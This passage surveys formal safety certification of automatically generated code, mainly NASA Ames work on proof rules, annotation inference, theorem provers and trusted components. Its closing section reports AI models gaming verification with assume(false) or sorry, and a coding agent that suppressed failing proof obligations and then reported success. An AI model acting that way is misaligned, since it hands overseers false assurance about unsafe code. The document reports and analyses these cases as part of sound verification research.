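| Sensor input usage | The program uses every sensor reading it receives when it computes its estimate | Kalman filters |
| Matrix symmetry | For certain matrices, m[i,j] = m[j,i] for all i and j | Kalman filters |
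| Vector norm | The elements of certain vectors add up to one | Data analysis |

A safety policy is a set of proof rules for showing from the program text alone that a program will never violate one of these properties. Testing can't show this, because nobody can run a program on every possible input. The rules are built from Hoare triples, written P {c} Q. A triple means that if P is true before the command c runs, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards. In a safety policy, it also means that c does nothing unsafe while it runs.

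The rules rely on some facts, such as the length of an array, that the program may not store. The policies therefore use shadow variables, which exist only in the logic. For array bounds, each array x has a shadow variable x_hi that holds its length. For initialization, each variable has a shadow variable that changes to INIT when the program assigns the original variable a value.

The rule for assignment under the array-bounds policy is

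Q[e/x] ∧ safe(e) {x := e} Q

Q[e/x] stands for Q with e in place of x. For example, y + 1 ≤ 10 must be true before x := y + 1 for x ≤ 10 to be true after it. safe(e) means that every array access in e is within bounds. If e is a[k], safe(e) is 1 ≤ k ≤ a_hi.

Writing to an array element has its own rule:

Q[upd(x, e₁, e₂)/x] ∧ safe(x[e₁]) ∧ safe(e₂) {x[e₁] := e₂} Q

The term upd(x, e₁, e₂) denotes an array that is the same as x except that it holds e₂ at position e₁. Plain substitution is not enough because two different expressions can refer to the same element. For instance, after x[i] := 0, x[j] is also 0 if j equals i.

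To prove Q after the loop "while b do c", the rule needs an invariant I and four conditions:

1. I is true when the program reaches the loop.
2. Whenever I is true, it is safe to evaluate b: I ⇒ safe(b).
3. If I and b are true, running c is safe and leaves I true: I ∧ b {c} I.
4. If I is true and b is false, Q follows: I ∧ ¬b ⇒ Q.

The first three conditions make the loop safe however many times it runs, by induction.

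### Whether the rules themselves are right

A proof does not establish that a program is safe if the rules behind it are wrong. A safety policy is sound if every program that can be proved safe under it is safe when it runs, and complete if every safe program can be proved safe under it. In 2002 Whalen and colleagues wrote that the soundness of their rules was "obvious". A year later, Denney and Fischer treated soundness as something to prove in *Correctness of Source-Level Safety Policies*.

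They proved both for a policy against division by zero, in a small language with assignments, conditionals and while loops. They then extended the result to array bounds and to limits on how often a program may write to or read from a memory location, which matters for spacecraft because flash memory wears out. The completeness result assumes that the logic can express the invariants a proof needs, and does not help find them. A final theorem generalizes the result to a broad class of safety properties, but the paper omits its proof. The paper does not work through matrix symmetry or the vector norm.

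Denney and Fischer also show how easily a plausible rule can go wrong. Their example is a rule for "if b then c" that lets the proof assume b was safe to evaluate, without requiring anyone to prove it. With this rule, one can prove that x = 1 or y = 3 is true after the program

`if 1/x ≠ 1 then (if x ≠ 0 then y := 3)`

On a machine where 1/0 returns a special value and the program continues, x = 0 is a counterexample. The program skips the assignment, and x is still 0.

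There is a similar gap in print in the group's own work. The while rule in Denney and Fischer's 2005 overview requires b to be safe only when the loop starts. Suppose that an array x has three elements, all positive, and consider

`i := 1; while x[i] > 0 do i := i + 1`

The first test reads x[1], which is within bounds, and the loop body doesn't access any array. With the invariant "true", the printed rule therefore accepts the program, even though it later reads x[4]. Condition 2 above, from the 2003 array-bounds policy, rejects the program because "true" does not imply 1 ≤ i ≤ 3. The general while rule in the 2003 paper's last theorem has the same gap. These may only be slips in the write-up, since the earlier published rules include the check. In the working system, however, no later component would catch such a mistake, because they all assume the rules are correct.

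### One program, from schema to proof

Denney and Fischer's 2005 overview illustrates the method with two loops, simplified from code that AutoBayes generated. Array a has n elements and array b has m, while f and g stand for arbitrary expressions:

```
A: for i := 1 to n do a[i] := f(i)
B: for i := 1 to n do b[a[i]] := g(i)
```

Loop A fills a, and loop B uses the contents of a as positions in b. The EM program for the mixture problem similarly assigns a guessed class c[k] to each measurement k and then sets q[k, c[k]] to 1. Loop B is safe only if every a[i] lies between 1 and m, which its own code does not guarantee.

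**Annotation templates.** The author of the schema behind loop A knows that the program will later use a as an index into b. The schema therefore contains an annotation template next to its code template, and AutoBayes fills in both at the same time. For loop A, this produces an invariant and a postcondition:

- Invariant: ∀j. 1 ≤ j < i ⇒ 1 ≤ a[j] ≤ m
- Postcondition: ∀j. 1 ≤ j ≤ n ⇒ 1 ≤ a[j] ≤ m

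In words, the elements filled so far are valid positions in b, and after the loop every element is. Users of the generator never see this work and don't have to change their specifications. It is slow for the developers, who have to study the generated code, work out which annotations it needs, trace each one back to a schema and generalize it into a template. They have to repeat this for each new safety property.

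These annotations are attached to loop A, but loop B needs the information. After AutoBayes has written the code, a separate pass, called propagation, carries each annotation forward until it reaches code that changes one of the annotation's variables. Loop B changes b and its own counter, but not a, n or m, so the postcondition of A becomes part of the invariant of B. (The overview prints a shorter invariant for B, 1 ≤ a[i] ≤ m. The rule for loops would require this to hold for i = n + 1 after the last iteration, but a has no such element, so the proof needs the full postcondition.) The pass can be simple because the generator rarely gives two names to the same piece of memory, and its developers know where it does. Propagation makes the code much longer. In Whalen and colleagues' example, a program grew from about 380 lines to 2,116.

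**Proof obligations.** The verification condition generator (VCG) applies the rules of the safety policy to the annotated code. It starts at the end of the program with the postcondition "true", because a safety proof requires nothing of the final result, and works backwards. At the assignment in loop B, the rule for array updates requires a[i] to be a valid position in b. The resulting proof obligation is

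(∀j. 1 ≤ j ≤ n ⇒ 1 ≤ a[j] ≤ m) ∧ 1 ≤ i ≤ n ⇒ 1 ≤ a[i] ≤ m

The proof is a single step, setting j to i. In loop A, the VCG must make sure that the invariant survives each pass. The elements before position i don't change, so only the new one matters:

1 ≤ i ≤ n ⇒ 1 ≤ f(i) ≤ m

This depends on f. If f(i) is a random whole number between 1 and m, the obligation is true. But if f(i) is i, with n = 4 and m = 3, the obligation requires i ≤ 3 for every i up to 4, which is false for i = 4. No proof exists, so the program doesn't get a certificate. The program is in fact unsafe, because loop B would write to b[4], one position past the end.

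**Simplification.** The developers kept the VCG simple enough for a person to check by reading it. It writes down the substitutions in the rules without carrying them out. The resulting obligations are too large for most provers, so a separate simplifier reduces them with rewrite rules. One rule splits P ⇒ (Q ∧ R) into P ⇒ Q and P ⇒ R. Another uses the fact that a matrix A + B C Bᵀ is symmetric if A and C are. The covariance prediction of the Kalman filter, F P Fᵀ + Q, has this form, so the prover only has to show that P and Q are symmetric. If a faulty schema left out the transpose, the rule would not apply, and the remaining obligation would usually be false.

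**Proving and checking.** A script adds axioms about arithmetic, arrays and matrices to each proof obligation. Denney and colleagues used 44 fixed axioms. The script also generated axioms for each obligation, such as 4 > 3, because most of the provers could not calculate with whole numbers. An automated theorem prover then searches for a proof.

The provers are large, heavily optimized programs, and *Practical Proof Checking for Program Certification*, by Sutcliffe, Denney and Fischer, gives two reasons to check their proofs. The longest proof in the Ames experiments had more than 8,000 steps, and several provers in the field's annual competition turned out to be unsound. A proof checker therefore goes through each finished proof, and the checked proofs together form the certificate. In the method that Sutcliffe and colleagues tested, the checker gives each step to a second prover, which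 has to show that the step's conclusion follows from its premises. This is far easier than finding the whole proof, but it requires trusting the second prover.

### Why a wrong annotation cannot make an unsafe program pass

The same unverified generator produces both the code and the annotations, but this does not make the proof circular. The VCG treats each annotation as an intermediate claim, which the proof may use only if another obligation establishes it.

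The unsafe program above, with f(i) = i, n = 4 and m = 3, shows how this works. If both loops are annotated with the bound a[i] ≤ 3 for every element of a, the obligation for loop A fails. If both have the bound a[i] ≤ 4, loop A passes, but loop B fails because a[i] ≤ 4 does not imply a[i] ≤ 3. If loop A has the bound 4 and loop B the bound 3, loop B's invariant does not follow from what is known when the program reaches it.

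The same is true of the two most extreme invariants for a while loop. With "false" as the invariant, conditions 2, 3 and 4 hold whatever unsafe operations the loop contains, because anything follows from a false statement. But condition 1 then requires "false" to be true when the program reaches the loop, and a sound proof can show that only if the program never gets there. With "true" as the invariant, condition 1 always holds, but the other three must be proved without any help from the invariant. The proof succeeds only if the loop and the code after it can be shown to be safe without that help.

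This argument holds even if a mistake affects both the code and its annotations. Denney and Fischer write that such code may be "functionally wrong" but will still run safely if the proof succeeds. A poor annotation can, however, cause a false alarm by preventing a safe program from passing. Whalen and colleagues' 2002 listing seems to contain an example. It gives c[k] ≤ M as the annotation for the assignment to q[k, c[k]], although the loop that fills q with zeros only covers columns 0 to M − 1. If q has no column M, the proof needs c[k] < M, which does not follow from the annotation. This is probably a misprint, but in a working system it would have kept the program from being certified without allowing an out-of-bounds write.

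### What still has to be trusted

The argument only works if the components that check the annotations are themselves correct. The trusted components are the ones whose errors could make an unsafe program pass:

| Component | Trusted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code generator, including annotations and propagation | No | Its errors lead to obligations that have no proof |
| Theorem prover | No, if a checker confirms its proofs | The checker rejects faulty steps |
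| Safety policy | Yes | A wrong rule can leave out a necessary check |
| VCG | Yes | It could apply a rule wrongly or skip an obligation |
| Axioms | Yes | A false axiom can make a false obligation provable |
| Simplifier | Yes, unless someone checks its rewriting | A wrong rewrite can turn a false obligation into a true one |
| Proof checker | Yes | It has the last word on each proof |

The group's own lists are shorter. Denney and colleagues name only the safety policy, the VCG and the proof checker, while the 2005 overview adds the axioms. The axioms do belong on the list, and so does the simplifier, because some of its rules are substantial assumptions. For example, one group of rules encodes the assumption that the random number generator always returns a number in the requested range. If the routine in the program's library ever returned m + 1, a program like the two-loop example could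 pass and still write outside b.

The simplifier should be manageable to check, because whenever it replaces a formula T with a simpler formula S, a prover can confirm that S implies T, so that a proof of S is enough. But in their later paper, Denney and Fischer report that they had not yet implemented this check. They also describe the program that converts obligations into each prover's input format as trusted. The trusted part is therefore larger than it appears from the published lists. It still looks far smaller than a 100,000-line generator, since even the most aggressive level of simplification has only 61 rules in its main phase.

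The first of three further problems outside the chain is the compiler. The proofs are about source code, and a faulty compiler can turn safe source code into unsafe machine code. Denney and Fischer recommend also certifying the machine code, for which proof-carrying code would be suitable.

The proofs also ignore rounding, because the VCG that Whalen and colleagues used treats real numbers as exact. The vector-norm property requires a sum of exactly one, but in standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. A proof about exact numbers can therefore be correct even though the running program slightly violates the property. Symmetry can fail in the same way, because two sums that are equal on paper may round differently.

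Finally, the proofs do not show that the program solves the user's problem, or that the specification describes the right problem. For example, the printed mixture program is missing a square root, so it stores a variance where it should store a standard deviation. None of the five policies would reject it for that error, because a program with the error can still stay within its array bounds, initialize every variable and keep its proportions adding up to one.

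## What the proofs established in tests, and what they left open

In 2002, Whalen and colleagues put a complete program through this process for the first time. They tried to prove that the mixture program, which sorts measured energies into classes, never accesses an array out of bounds and never divides by zero. The VCG turned the 2,116 lines of annotated code into 69 proof obligations. The theorem prover E-Setheo proved 65 of them within a limit of two minutes each. The group split each of the other four into two smaller formulas, which E-Setheo then proved. The proofs took 323 seconds in total.

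They also ran PolySpace, a commercial tool that checks code for possible run-time errors without executing it, on a C version of the program. PolySpace took about an hour on the same computer and found most of the code safe. It could not show that the nested array access q[k, c[k]] was safe, because this depends on information that the annotations supply but PolySpace must infer from the code.

However, PolySpace also warned of a possible integer overflow in a loop counter, and the group's safety policy had no rule about overflow. This gap can matter even for array bounds, because the proof rules use ordinary arithmetic, in which adding one always gives a larger number. On a computer, adding one to the largest integer can give a negative number, and a program that used the result as an index would go outside the array despite its proof. Whalen and colleagues don't say whether this counter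 could overflow.

The test covered a single program, and at that point only the schemas for EM had annotations.

### Four programs and seven provers

The main study followed in 2005, with a revised system that covered both generators and all five safety policies. Denney and colleagues used four existing specifications. The two for AutoFilter came from the attitude control system of Deep Space 1 and from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking at the International Space Station. The two for AutoBayes came from the work on Hubble images. One program divides an image into regions, and the other fits a two-dimensional Gaussian curve to it.

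Not every policy applies to every program, so there were 13 experiments. The table shows how many obligations remained after simplification, with E-Setheo's proof times in brackets. The figures are from Denney and Fischer.

| Program | Lines of code | Array bounds | Initialization | Sensor input usage | Matrix symmetry | Vector norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | 431 | 1 (1 s) | 74 (84 s) | 21, one false (202 s) | 865 (794 s) | – |
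| Docking simulation | 755 | 4 (3 s) | 71 (88 s) | 1, false | 480 (510 s) | – |
| Image regions | 517 | 1 (1 s) | 121 (109 s) | – | – | 14 (12 s) |
| Gaussian fit | 1,039 | 20 (16 s) | 316 (259 s) | – | – | – |

Array bounds, the main concern of earlier work on proof-carrying code, were the easiest property. Three of the four programs needed no annotations from their schemas for them.

The simplifier had already done much of the work by this stage. The VCG originally produced 366 obligations, many of them very large. Denney and colleagues prepared seven versions of them, from raw to fully simplified, which came to more than 25,000 proof tasks. They gave each of seven provers up to a minute per task. For initialization, the provers solved these percentages:

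| Prover | Raw obligations | Fully simplified |
|---|---|---|
| DCTP | 8.5 | 99.3 |
| E-Setheo | 7.9 | 100.0 |
| E | 20.7 | 99.0 |
| Gandalf | 23.2 | 100.0 |
| Otter | 6.7 | 95.7 |
| Spass | 72.6 | 99.1 |
| Vampire | 8.5 | 99.8 |

For the docking program, the initialization policy produced only two obligations, each joining many claims with "and". Splitting them gave 957 separate tasks. The simplifier then removed tasks that are true because of their form alone, such as P ⇒ P, which left 202. Simple arithmetic reduced the number to 194, and rules about reading and writing arrays reduced it to 71.

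Some of the tasks that the provers could not prove look trivial to a person. For example, if a matrix is symmetric and the program overwrites entries on its diagonal, the matrix stays symmetric, because each diagonal entry is its own mirror image. In the logic, however, every write creates a new array from the previous one, and the prover has to work out which write applies at each position. E-Setheo failed on a 2×2 matrix with two writes. Spass proved that case but failed on a 3×3 matrix, while the real programs led to tasks with up to 36 writes to a 6×6 matrix.

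The array rules avoid this search by looking up each position in advance. Neither write affects row 0, column 1 of the 2×2 matrix, so the simplifier replaces the whole expression with the old entry r[0,1]. It likewise reduces the expression for row 1, column 0 to r[1,0]. This leaves r[0,1] = r[1,0], which is already an assumption.

Much of the difficulty with the raw obligations came from converting the formulas into clauses (simple statements joined by "or"), which the provers do before searching for a proof. When Denney and colleagues gave Gandalf a better converter and changed nothing else, its score on the raw initialization tasks rose from 23.2 to 78.0 percent.

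For the vector norm policy, the simplifier carries out a central step of the proof. Showing that a running total is correct requires an argument by induction that the sum of the first n elements plus the next element is the sum of the first n + 1. The provers aren't suited to induction, so a rewrite rule makes this step for them. A proof checker never examines the step, because the simplifier has finished before the prover starts. With all the general rules but none of those written for this policy, no prover solved more than 59.4 percent of the tasks, whereas six of the seven solved every task when the policy's rules were included.

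After full simplification, E-Setheo proved every valid obligation. Denney and colleagues single out one variant, E-Setheo-03F, but two others did equally well in their detailed results. This is good evidence that existing provers were powerful enough to prove these obligations, given enough preparation.

A program gets its certificate only if the prover succeeds on every obligation, so even the high percentages for the other provers could leave programs uncertified. E missed about six of the 582 initialization tasks, and six failures are enough to block all four programs. Denney and colleagues found that the few hard tasks were spread evenly across the experiments. Newer provers did not always do better. Vampire 6.0 solved all the vector-norm tasks, but Vampire 7.0 solved only 71.4 percent of them, so upgrading the prover could leave a program without a certificate.

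The study reports results only for these four programs, and the developers wrote the policy-specific rules for situations that came up often, so it is harder to say how the system would do on new ones.

### Speed compared with PolySpace

In their 2004 paper, Denney and colleagues compared their system's running times with PolySpace's on the two Kalman filter programs. They generated and proved each program under three policies: array bounds, initialization and sensor input usage. The three runs took a total of about 125 seconds for Deep Space 1 and 198 for the docking simulation, while PolySpace took 1,348 and 1,926 seconds.

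The two tools didn't check the same properties, though. PolySpace's fixed set of checks is broader than any one policy, and the group considered the three policies together only a good approximation to it. But PolySpace can't check matrix symmetry, which took E-Setheo another 757 and 473 seconds to prove.

The times also leave out the developers' work on the annotations, which PolySpace doesn't need. Denney and colleagues add that tools like PolySpace raise many false alarms on code with complicated array accesses, but they don't report a count for these two programs. The comparison shows the proofs were fast enough to be practical, but it can't establish which tool is better.

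### Two false obligations

Both false obligations came from the policy on sensor input usage, which requires a filter to use all the input it receives. The specifications for Deep Space 1 and the docking simulation each declared a vector of initial state values, but the programs used only some of its elements. Denney and Fischer blame a "sloppy specification" rather than the generator. The policy was still useful, because the failed proofs pointed to input that the programs did not use. In another program, the unused input could be a sensor reading that somebody forgot to include in the model.

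A proof can fail because the code is unsafe, but also because an annotation is wrong, an axiom is missing, or the prover ran out of time. The group therefore built a browser that links each proof obligation to the lines of code it came from, so that a person can look for the cause.

The 2004 paper contradicts this account, reporting that E-Setheo proved all tasks for the same two programs. For Deep Space 1, the sensor policy produced 21 obligations in both 2004 and 2005, so they were probably the same ones, including the false one. E-Setheo could have proved a false obligation only if there was an error in the prover, the simplifier or the axioms. It seems much more likely that the 2004 paper was loosely worded. Both 2005 papers report and explain the false obligations, so they are the better guide.

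### Checking the proofs

Denney and colleagues call the provers "the weakest link in the certification chain", and in the 2005 study they tested a proof-checking system called Ivy as a remedy. Ivy converts a formula into clauses, uses Otter to search for a proof, and then checks that proof. Both the converter and the checker have formal proofs of correctness.

On the fully simplified obligations, and with a reduced set of axioms because Ivy had trouble with the full set, it produced checked proofs for:

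- 100 percent of the array-bounds obligations
- 89.2 percent of the initialization obligations
- 65.0 percent of the sensor-use obligations

E-Setheo had proved all the valid obligations in these groups, so proof search was further along than proof checking. The study reports no Ivy results for matrix symmetry or the vector norm.

Ivy only checks the proofs Otter finds, so the missing proofs are ones Otter didn't find, not ones Ivy rejected. Otter was one of the weaker provers, and without Ivy it also solved just 65.0 percent of the sensor-use tasks. On the initialization tasks, Otter did better without Ivy, solving 95.7 percent. One likely reason is that Ivy's converter doesn't record which clauses are axioms and which belong to the statement to be proved, and Otter uses this information to direct its search.

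Ivy couldn't check E-Setheo's proofs at all. The study's best result, a proof of every valid obligation, therefore depends on trusting E-Setheo.

Sutcliffe and colleagues then tested their alternative, in which a second prover confirms each step, on 109 of the group's obligations. Denney and colleagues consider this checking weaker than Ivy's because nobody has formally verified the second prover. According to TPTP's *Certifiable Program Synthesis at NASA*, the group's obligations were also added to the TPTP library, a public collection of test problems for theorem provers. Other researchers can try to prove them there without access to the generators.

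### Proving that a filter is optimal

A safe Kalman filter can still give poor estimates. Take the single wheel again, with a variance of 4 for the predicted speed and 1 for the sensor. If the filter moves a fraction y of the way from the prediction to the reading, the variance of its error is

P(y) = 4(1 − y)² + y²

The derivative, 10y − 8, is zero at y = 0.8, which is the Kalman gain. A program that always used y = 0.5 would produce estimates with a variance of 1.25 instead of 0.8, but it could still satisfy the safety policies.

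In 2003, Roşu, Venkatesan and colleagues, in *Certifying Optimality of State Estimation Programs*, presented a certifier for this stronger property. With several variables, the filter has to minimize the sum of the diagonal entries of

P(y) = (I − yH) P⁻ (I − yH)ᵀ + y R yᵀ

where y is now a matrix. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

−2(H P⁻)ᵀ + 2y(H P⁻ Hᵀ + R) = 0, and therefore y = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

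which is the formula for the Kalman gain K. The certifier has to confirm this derivation and connect it to the program.

The certifier takes a program annotated with the statistical model, assertions between the lines of code, and hints for proving those assertions. One assertion is that the computed gain minimizes the error. The certifier first proves that the estimate entering the loop is the best available before any reading. It then goes through the loop line by line and proves that if the estimate entering step k is the best available before that step's reading, the program computes the best estimate from the new reading and the best prediction for step k + 1.

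The researchers certified three kinds of filter: the simple one, a variant that works with the inverse of P, and the extended Kalman filter for nonlinear problems. Annotations expanded the simple filter's code from eight lines to about 300, and the certifier took about a minute. Roşu and colleagues put the proof at more than 100,000 basic steps. This may be an estimate, since Leuştean and Roşu (2003), in *Certifying Kalman Filters*, calculate 105,000 steps from the running time and an assumed prover speed.

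An earlier proof for the simple filter needed more than 400 hints from a person. Leuştean and Roşu reduced the number of hints to five for all three filters together by adding 34 lemmas, most of them routine rearrangements of matrix expressions. People still had to write the lemmas and the matrix theory behind them. Roşu and colleagues describe formalizing this theory as "by far the most tedious part of this project".

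The specification of the simple filter contains about 45 axioms and assumptions. Among other things, it assumes that the initial estimate is the best available, that the noise is independent from one step to the next, and that the best new estimate is a linear combination of the prediction and the reading. The researchers had to make explicit several assumptions that textbook proofs rely on without stating. For the extended filter, they also assume that the linear approximations are exact, so the proof shows only that the filter is optimal for the approximation, not that it is optimal for the nonlinear system.

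One axiom states that a matrix minimizes a function exactly when the derivative there is zero. This is false in general, because the derivative can also be zero at a maximum. AutoBayes's schema for finding a maximum has a similar flaw, since it does not rule out minima. The axiom gives the right answer in the wheel example because P(y) is a parabola that opens upwards.

The certifier accepts only programs with a single loop, written in AutoFilter's intermediate language. It doesn't cover the later translation into C++ or check for overflow, mixed-up units or rounding errors. Rounding was still a research topic in 2019, when Evangelidis and Parker's *Quantitative Verification of Numerical Stability for Kalman Filters* presented a framework for analysing it, built on PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models. By the time of the 2003 paper, AutoFilter could write the annotations for optimality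 itself, but only for the simple filter.

In *On the Verification of Synthesized Kalman Filters*, Gamboa, Cowles and Van Baalen first used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the Kalman equations give the best linear estimate and that P⁻ and P are the true error covariances. They then only had to show that a program computes these equations.

The mathematics took most of the effort. Of the about 18,000 lines in the proof files, nearly 15,000 deal with linear algebra. The file for the sample program has 161 lines. ACL2 checked that program automatically once it had hints linking five program variables to their mathematical counterparts. A generator could write such hints along with the code.

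The sample was an easy case, however, because it used the same matrix operations as the theory. Gamboa and colleagues left open whether other generated filters would be as easy to verify. A program that multiplies matrices element by element in nested loops would probably be harder, and AutoFilter generates such code for some target platforms.

Their proof also has gaps. They assume that the matrix inverse in the gain formula exists, that their formula for the derivative is correct, and that a zero derivative marks a minimum. The most serious gap is a rule that sets the expected value of p equal to p. This is true only if p is not random, but they could not state that condition in ACL2.

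Taken literally, the rule contradicts the assumptions of ordinary Kalman filters. Let e be the error of the predicted wheel speed and v the sensor noise. The filter assumes that e² has an expected value of 4, v² of 1, and ev of 0. If every quantity equaled its expected value, as the rule implies, then e² = 4, v² = 1 and ev = 0, which is impossible. Gamboa and colleagues knew about this problem and let ACL2 use the rule only under tightly controlled circumstances. ACL2 checked the algebra, but a person still has to confirm that p was not random each time the proof used the rule.

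## Checking code from other generators and from AI models

By 2006, putting annotations into the schemas no longer worked reliably, even for the group's own generators. AutoBayes had kept changing, and its annotation templates were out of date. For two versions of the program that divides Hubble images into regions, 6 of 105 and 10 of 114 proof obligations failed, although both versions were safe. Denney and Fischer (2006), in *A Generic Annotation Inference Algorithm for the Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code*, call this "entropic decay".

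Adding templates also requires the generator's source code, which often rules out commercial generators, and the work has to be repeated for each new safety property. Denney and Fischer therefore developed annotation inference, which works out the annotations from the finished code and leaves the generator unchanged.

### How annotation inference works

The method relies on generators using the same idioms repeatedly. AutoBayes and AutoFilter, for example, initialize a matrix in only three ways: with one assignment per element, with a nested loop that gives every element the same value, or with a nested loop that treats the diagonal differently. Denney and Fischer describe these idioms with patterns. Some patterns recognize definitions, where a variable acquires the safety property, and others recognize uses, where the program relies on that property. For the initialization property, a definition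 assigns a value to a variable and a use reads it.

Their example, modeled on AutoFilter's output, is a short program that works on two vectors, A and B, of length n. It has four parts, in this order:

- A series of separate assignments fills A, one element at a time.
- A loop fills B by setting each element B[i] to the same number, with i running from 1 to n.
- Three assignments set the totals s, t and d to zero.
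- A last loop goes through both vectors. It adds up the elements of A in s, the elements of B in t, and the products A[i] × B[i] in d, which gives the dot product.

To show that the last loop never reads an element without a value, the VCG needs an invariant that covers both vectors. The algorithm deals with one vector at a time. For B, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the statements in the last loop that read B.
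2. It follows the possible execution paths backwards from there. At the top of the loop, the path splits. One branch leads to the previous pass through the same loop and goes round in a circle, so the algorithm drops it. The other runs past the assignments to s, t and d to the loop that fills B.
3. A pattern recognizes that whole loop as the definition of B. The algorithm gives it the invariant "B[1] to B[i − 1] have values" and the postcondition "B[1] to B[n] have values".
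4. It adds the postcondition wherever the path needs it. Here, only the last loop does, so the postcondition becomes part of that loop's invariant.

The series of separate assignments defines A, and the path back to them passes through the loop that fills B. That loop doesn't read or change A, but the VCG carries information about A past a loop only if the loop's invariant mentions A. The algorithm therefore adds "A[1] to A[n] have values" to the annotations of both loops.

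A pattern match is only a guess. For the assignments to A, the algorithm checks that the first sets A[1] and the last sets A[n], but not that every element in between is set. If the generator had left out A[2], the algorithm would still treat all of A as having values. The VCG would then require a proof that A[2] has a value, which is impossible because no statement has given it one. A wrong or missing pattern, like a wrong annotation in a schema, can therefore only cause a false alarm.

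Denney and Fischer compared the two methods on the initialization property:

| Program | Failed obligations, annotations from schemas | Failed obligations, inferred annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 19 |
| Docking simulation | 0 of 27 | 0 of 24 |
| Image regions, version 1 | 6 of 105 | 0 of 109 |
| Image regions, version 2 | 10 of 114 | 5 of 108 |

The five remaining failures came from one missing pattern. Inference was slower than filling in templates, taking 54 seconds instead of 22 for version 1 of the image program. But the proofs for that version took 202 seconds instead of 628, probably because the prover no longer spent time on obligations it couldn't prove.

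Two years later, in *Generating Customized Verifiers for Automatically Generated Code*, Denney and Fischer (2008) reported proofs of every obligation for three versions of the image program. They also mention that an extension to AutoFilter had made their earlier hand-written inference code for it obsolete. Inference code could therefore still go out of date when a generator changed, but it was easier to repair because all the knowledge about idioms was now in one place. By then, initialization took 8 annotation rules for AutoBayes and 6 for AutoFilter, with 5 in common.

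### AutoCert and NASA's navigation software

Because inference needs only the finished code, it also works for generators whose source is secret. Denney and Fischer built the tool AutoCert around this inference and applied it to Real-Time Workshop, a MathWorks product that turns block diagrams into C code. *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* cites an estimate that half of all NASA projects used this product and its companion Simulink for at least some of their code. One of these projects was Constellation, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon.

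For Constellation's navigation software, they checked that the code never mixes up coordinate frames. The same velocity has different components in different frames. One common frame has axes pointing north, east and down. To convert from it to the frame of the navigation platform, the software multiplies by the matrix

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| cos δ | sin δ | 0 |
| −sin δ | cos δ | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

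where δ is the vehicle's heading minus the platform's azimuth. If δ is 90 degrees, a velocity of 10 metres per second to the north is (10, 0, 0) in the first frame and (0, −10, 0) in the second. A C program stores both as three plain numbers, so a compiler can't notice if the code adds one to the other.

Real-Time Workshop spreads the calculation of such a matrix across several temporary variables. An AutoCert pattern traces each entry back through them, for instance to find that the first entry is the cosine of the difference between two inputs. The prover then has to confirm the match. It also uses axioms about frames. For example, if M₁ converts from frame 1 to frame 2 and M₂ from frame 2 to frame 3, then M₂M₁ converts from frame 1 to frame 3. If the program multiplied by the wrong matrix, the intermediate frames would not match and the axiom would not apply.

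In the 2008 study, AutoCert checked two components of a navigation subsystem, which Real-Time Workshop had merged into one 807-line program. The components led to 33 and 31 proof obligations, and the proofs took about six and five minutes respectively. Writing the 15 annotation rules for coordinate frames beforehand took about a month, mostly spent understanding the mathematics and how the code implemented it. Putting the axioms about matrices and frames into a form the provers could use was even more work.

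AutoCert also writes a report in English for the people who review the code. Denney and Fischer argue that without an explanation, reviewers would replace trust in the generator with trust in the verifier. The report lists the requirements and the assumptions about the inputs, and explains step by step how the requirements follow from the assumptions. Denney and Fischer's *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* includes a sample report with a warning that no proof used the longitude or latitude of the launch pad. This may be harmless, or it may mean that the program doesn't use something it should.

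To test the reports, Denney and Fischer asked a reviewer to trace some generated code by hand. The reviewer gave up after four hours, partly because the optimizer had reused variable names for unrelated purposes. In one program, a variable called `sin_theta` holds a speed. With a report, the same reviewer found it easier to trace another part of the code, but still wanted better links between the code and the mathematics. A trial with one reviewer is weak evidence. The reports can also be long, and the one for a 201-line program has 38 pages.

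None of these evaluations reports a bug in Real-Time Workshop or in the group's own generators. They show that AutoCert can certify real code, but not how often it would expose a faulty generator. An error in the code should make a proof fail, but a missing pattern does too, so someone has to determine the cause of each failure.

### What the safety cases still assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Basir, Denney and Fischer (2009), in *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code*, built one by hand for an AutoFilter program, using the information that annotation inference records. They call proofs "no panacea" because users also need to know what a proof assumes. Their safety case lists these limits and assumptions:

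- The proofs don't show that the program ever finishes.
- They apply to the generator's intermediate code, before its translation into the final programming language.
- They cover only one safety property, in this case initialization.
- The safety policy must be sound.
- The argument must include every variable, every place where the program reads one, every path to that place and every proof obligation.

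The lack of a termination proof matters for the mixture program, for example, which could run forever without violating any of the safety policies if its numbers never settled. Basir and colleagues planned a second safety case for the certification system itself, including its proof rules and theorem prover.

### Language models as untrusted producers

Like AutoBayes, a large language model is too complex for anyone to verify directly. The Ames argument never depended on the generator, so it also applies to a model that writes a program together with a proof. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) makes this point about a compiler for which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of proof. The guarantee comes from the proof checker and is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which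 proposes a formal language for AI agents that do science, cites Necula's 1997 paper on proof-carrying code as the model for its untrusted producer and trusted checker.

Most of the recent work on programs uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both resemble the Ames system in that the author adds annotations and the tool turns them into proof obligations for an automated solver. In Lean, the author supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

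Unlike AutoBayes, AI models are often trained or prompted to pass the check, which can encourage shortcuts. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had to screen their models' answers for `assume(false)`, which lets Dafny prove anything, and for `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof in Lean. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and then reported success. Mistakes in the trusted components therefore matter more with AI models, which may find a flaw in the checker by trial and error, whereas AutoBayes could hit on one only by accident.

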